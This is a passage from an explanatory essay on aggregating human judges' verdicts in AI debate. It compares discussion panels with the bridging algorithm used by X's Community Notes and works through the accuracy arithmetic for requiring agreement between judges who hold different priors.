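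This doesn't show that discussion would help a panel judging a debate. The paper covers only two experiments, both about general knowledge, and no skilled advocate was trying to mislead anybody. Numerical guesses that are too high can also cancel out those that are too low, but this can't happen with a choice between two answers, where there is only one way to be wrong. When Carro and colleagues had small groups discuss a debate before answering, the groups' accuracy didn't improve.

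One arrangement worth testing is to have several small panels discuss the debate separately and then vote. A persuasive but mistaken juror could then mislead only one panel.

### Requiring agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a different kind of panel. Contributors write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate how helpful the notes are. X originally went by majority rule but replaced it with a "bridging" algorithm, which favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) describes how it uses past ratings to estimate where each contributor and each note stands. In simplified form,

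**expected rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)**

Suppose 60 of 100 raters are on the left and 40 on the right. Under majority rule, a note that pleased everyone on the left and nobody on the right would pass. In the bridging algorithm, the last term, the match between the raters' positions and the note's, accounts for that pattern, so the note gets a low helpfulness score. A note that most people on both sides liked would get a high score and be shown publicly.

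Some evidence suggests that these notes help readers. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes a study in which people who saw the notes were better at identifying misleading posts, whatever their politics. They also trusted the notes more than labels that gave no explanation. The notes' effect on the spread of posts is unclear. One analysis found that they reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61 percent on average, but a later one by the same researchers found no effect on engagement. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) adds that notes can lead to angrier replies and draw attention to the posts they correct.

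Requiring broad agreement also keeps many accurate notes from appearing. The review *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report on election misinformation in which 74 percent of accurate notes never gained enough agreement to be published. Others appeared only after most of the spread had happened.

The algorithm can also bridge the wrong divide. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) refitted the algorithm's model to 212.9 million ratings, using two dimensions of disagreement instead of X's one, and found a second divide that X's system leaves out. When a note splits people along that divide, the system can score it as if it were simply less appealing.

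A similar rule for AI debate would accept a verdict only when judges with different prior beliefs agree. Suppose a panel has one of Carro and colleagues' judges with a true general belief (right 70 percent of the time after a debate) and one with a false general belief (44 percent), and their errors are independent:

**both right = 0.70 × 0.44 ≈ 31 percent**

**both wrong = 0.30 × 0.56 ≈ 17 percent**

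The judges would agree in about 48 percent of debates and be right in about 65 percent of those, compared with 57 percent for one judge picked at random. The other 52 percent would end without a verdict. In training, those debates could earn no reward, but someone who needed an answer would have to get it another way.

For a panel to correct an error, its judges also have to differ in whatever way causes it. People on opposite sides of a political question may be equally impressed by a long speech, and then their agreement would not protect against a bias toward length.
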